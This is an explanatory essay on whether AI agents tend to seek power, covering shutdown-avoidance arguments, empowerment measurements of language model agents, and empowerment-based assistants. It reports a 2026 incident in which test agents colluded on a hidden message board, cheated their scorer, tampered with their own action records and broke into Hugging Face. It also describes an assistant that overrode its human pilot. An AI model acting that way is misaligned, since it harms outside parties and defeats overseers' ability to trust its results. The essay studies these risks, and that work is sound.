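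Each claim is harder to establish than the one before it. Money helps with most people's goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Fewer still would try to take over the world. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments for the thesis don't establish the last claim.

Thorstad thinks Turner and colleagues' theorem is mainly about avoiding shutdown. An agent might resist shutdown without wanting to take anything from anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they don't argue for this at length. Power in their sense would be just as useful to an agent that wanted to save whales.

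Thorstad also proposes replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like counting sheep and can never leave. If there are 90 such states and 9 places to stay outside, independent random rewards would make Dreamland the best choice 10 times out of 11. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would then disable themselves by going there. If that reasoning is right, the danger is easy to fix. But if a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then we can learn little about shutdown from counting states either.

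Agents trained on empowerment are an exception, because they might choose Dreamland for its many equivalent states. If forced to choose, an agent that counted each state separately would have 6.5 bits of empowerment in Dreamland and 3.2 bits outside. Ji and colleagues had to add noise to stop their robot from exploiting tiny movements in a similar way. An agent trained to do something useful has no such reason to prefer a large number of equivalent states.

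Thorstad's last objection is that reshuffling an agent's values doesn't show how the agent will behave. Someone who could help an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Adding more crimes to the list increases the share of reshuffled values that favour crime, but it doesn't make this person more likely to commit one. That likelihood depends on how the person's upbringing, or the agent's training, produced their values.

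This is the most serious of these objections, and the experiments on intrinsic rewards support it. Researchers chose the formulas and variables in those rewards, often because other choices had produced useless behaviour, so the rewards are not a random sample of possible ones. But the objection is reassuring only to the extent that training reliably produces the values developers want.

Thorstad has some confidence in this for language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they understand ordinary morality well. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This answer shows that the model can identify what people would object to, but it is weaker evidence about what an agent will do partway through a long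 task that it can't complete honestly.

Tarsney doesn't claim that future AI agents will have random goals, and leaves open whether they will be hard to align with human values. But Tarsney points out that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Thorstad's objections weaken the argument that catastrophe is likely without showing that the chance is small.

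### Do capable language model agents have more empowerment?

Evidence about the thesis has to come from agents with other goals. A language model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as clicking a link or typing into a form, to carry out an assigned task. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured how much influence such agents had over what happened next, without rewarding them for it.

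Their method, EELMA, works on recorded runs. It takes the text that describes the present situation, the agent's action and the text from a randomly chosen later moment. A neural network turns each into a list of numbers. The program then learns to judge how well the later text fits the present one, both with and without knowledge of the action. The difference estimates

effective empowerment = average of log₂ [ P(later state | present state, action) / P(later state | present state) ]

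If knowing the action raises the probability of what followed from 1/4 to 1, that step contributes 2 bits.

Song and colleagues checked the method on a small grid world and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks on three rods. Its estimates closely followed the empowerment values they calculated directly. As in Klyubin and colleagues' work, an agent surrounded by boxes had more empowerment if it could move them. When the team stopped asking the models to reason step by step, empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle, and the agents did worse at their tasks.

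The more realistic tests used WebArena, which contains working copies of several kinds of website, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that ranking the agents by empowerment gives the same order as ranking them by task reward.

| Setting | Link between empowerment and task reward |
|---|---|
| WebArena: GitLab, Reddit and shop administration | 0.83 to 0.94 |
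| WebArena: shopping | Flat |
| WebArena: all four kinds of site together | 0.39 |
| τ-bench: airline | Same order for all three models |
| τ-bench: retail | Reversed |
| τ-bench: both together | 0.71 |

The high correlations come from only four models, so they are weaker evidence than they look. The exceptions are more informative. In the shopping tasks, the agents navigated the site well enough but may have had trouble reasoning about prices. In the retail tasks, smaller models invented invalid commands that produced many different error messages, which the method counted as influence. Another model, Qwen2.5-32B, left the copy of Reddit for outside websites in about 40% of its runs, which raised its empowerment while it failed its tasks. Like the robot with many footholds, these agents had influence over things that don't matter.

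Song and colleagues also looked for moments when an agent gains access to more than before. They removed the automatic login from the shop administration site, so the agent had to find a password on another page and type it in. GPT-4o, when it could remember its previous step, logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. (True empowerment can't be negative, but the estimate can.)

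The task required the agents to log in, so this result doesn't show that they tend to seek access. Song and colleagues acknowledge that high empowerment need not mean power-seeking. A better test would offer the password to agents that could finish their task without it.

Another weakness of the formula as an alarm for power-seeking is that it depends on the agent's actions varying. If an agent types the right password half the time, and later pages always reveal whether it did, that step carries 1 bit. If the agent types the right password every time, an observer could already predict its action, so the exact value is zero. An agent that seized access at every opportunity would therefore not stand out by this measure.

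The results give moderate support to the idea that influence and success are correlated in agents trained for other things. They don't show that the agents seek influence because it is useful, since a more capable agent may simply have more effect on the world as it does its work.

### Cheating on a test by breaking into a company

An incident in July 2026 gives more direct evidence about motives. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another were communicating on an unsanctioned message board.

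In the ExploitGym test, an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that one agent concluded it couldn't solve its task legitimately and set up the message board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags. They then mistakenly worried that the automatic scorer would fail them for getting a flag by cheating, and spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate, including by tampering with the scorer and records of their own actions.

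The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and about 700 agents joined it. The investigators read the agents' written reasoning to find out why. The most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or shared infrastructure and login credentials.

The agents sought information, access and resources because these would help them get a good score, which is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom described. They also broke into another company's systems for a test result, which bears on Thorstad's argument about moral understanding. Their behavior is still far from an attempt to disempower humanity, and Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

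Self-preservation fits the thesis less well. Some agents recruited "sacrificial" agents to end their own runs, which would trigger hidden programs that reported how the scorer worked. Agents with a strong drive to keep running would have been hard to recruit. The thesis can accommodate this, because survival is only a means and an agent may give it up if that serves its goal better. But this behavior shows that resource seeking and self-preservation don't have to occur together.

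One incident can't show that agents with many different goals would behave this way. These agents all faced the same kind of test, which already required them to break into software, and there was no comparison group with a harmless or easier task. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI limited them to studying the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in connection with the attack, and nearly all their data came from a single week.

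### Could an AI be safe if it maximized people's empowerment?

If power helps with almost any goal, the thesis might also offer a way to make AI helpful. An AI could make people healthier, richer and better informed, and let them decide what to do with that, without needing a detailed model of what they value. Supporters of this idea argue that power stays useful even though human values are complicated and change over time. A designer would take the reward that might make an AI selfish and calculate it for people instead of for the AI.

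Franzmeyer and colleagues tested a simple version in a grid world, where an assistant tried to keep another agent's options open. The assistant opened a door for the other agent. If it looked far enough ahead, it also moved aside to let the agent through a tunnel to a reward. With a shorter horizon, it blocked the way because the agent would have few options inside the tunnel.

Critics reply that people want power mostly for what they can do with it, and doing something usually means giving up other options. Someone who spends savings on a holiday or commits to a career has fewer options afterwards, so an AI that maximized only options would have a reason to prevent such choices. It might also change what people want. For example, it could spend Monday earning money to give to someone on Tuesday, or it could spend Monday making that person want power more, so that they gather more resources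 from Tuesday on. The first plan is helpful, but it is unclear why it would score higher under the formula. The critics add that people want fun, and want not to suffer, as ends in themselves. These values help determine whether a future is good, so an AI that treated them as dispensable would leave out something essential.

Supporters answer that the conflict is mostly between the short term and the long term. They say that over a long enough period, increasing a person's power is the best way to serve almost any set of values, and that an AI could learn people's actual preferences to handle the exceptions. They also think an AI more capable than people would find it easier to create wealth for them than to change their minds. This reply concedes a lot, because the AI would still need to learn human values, and somebody would have to decide when the long term begins.

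*AvE* (Du and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this difficulty. Its assistant is meant to help a person land a simulated spacecraft. The assistant helped when empowerment had a moderate weight in its reward, but when the weight was too high, it overrode the pilot and kept the craft hovering, because a craft in the air has more places it can still go than one that has landed. Supporters attribute this to the game being very short. They argue that a longer horizon would favour landing if fuel ran out and the pilot had things to do afterwards. That is plausible, but the safety of the design then depends on choosing the horizon and the weight correctly. The bystanders in Yang and colleagues' work also raise the question of whose empowerment to count.

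A more technical objection is that a person may be unable to use the influence that empowerment measures. For example, a person might face four unlabeled buttons, each of which reliably leads to a different future. Their choice completely determines the outcome, so their empowerment is 2 bits, but they can only guess which button leads to the future they want. An AI could raise people's empowerment by giving them many more such buttons. POWER would not solve this problem, because it assumes that the person already knows the best policy for every goal.
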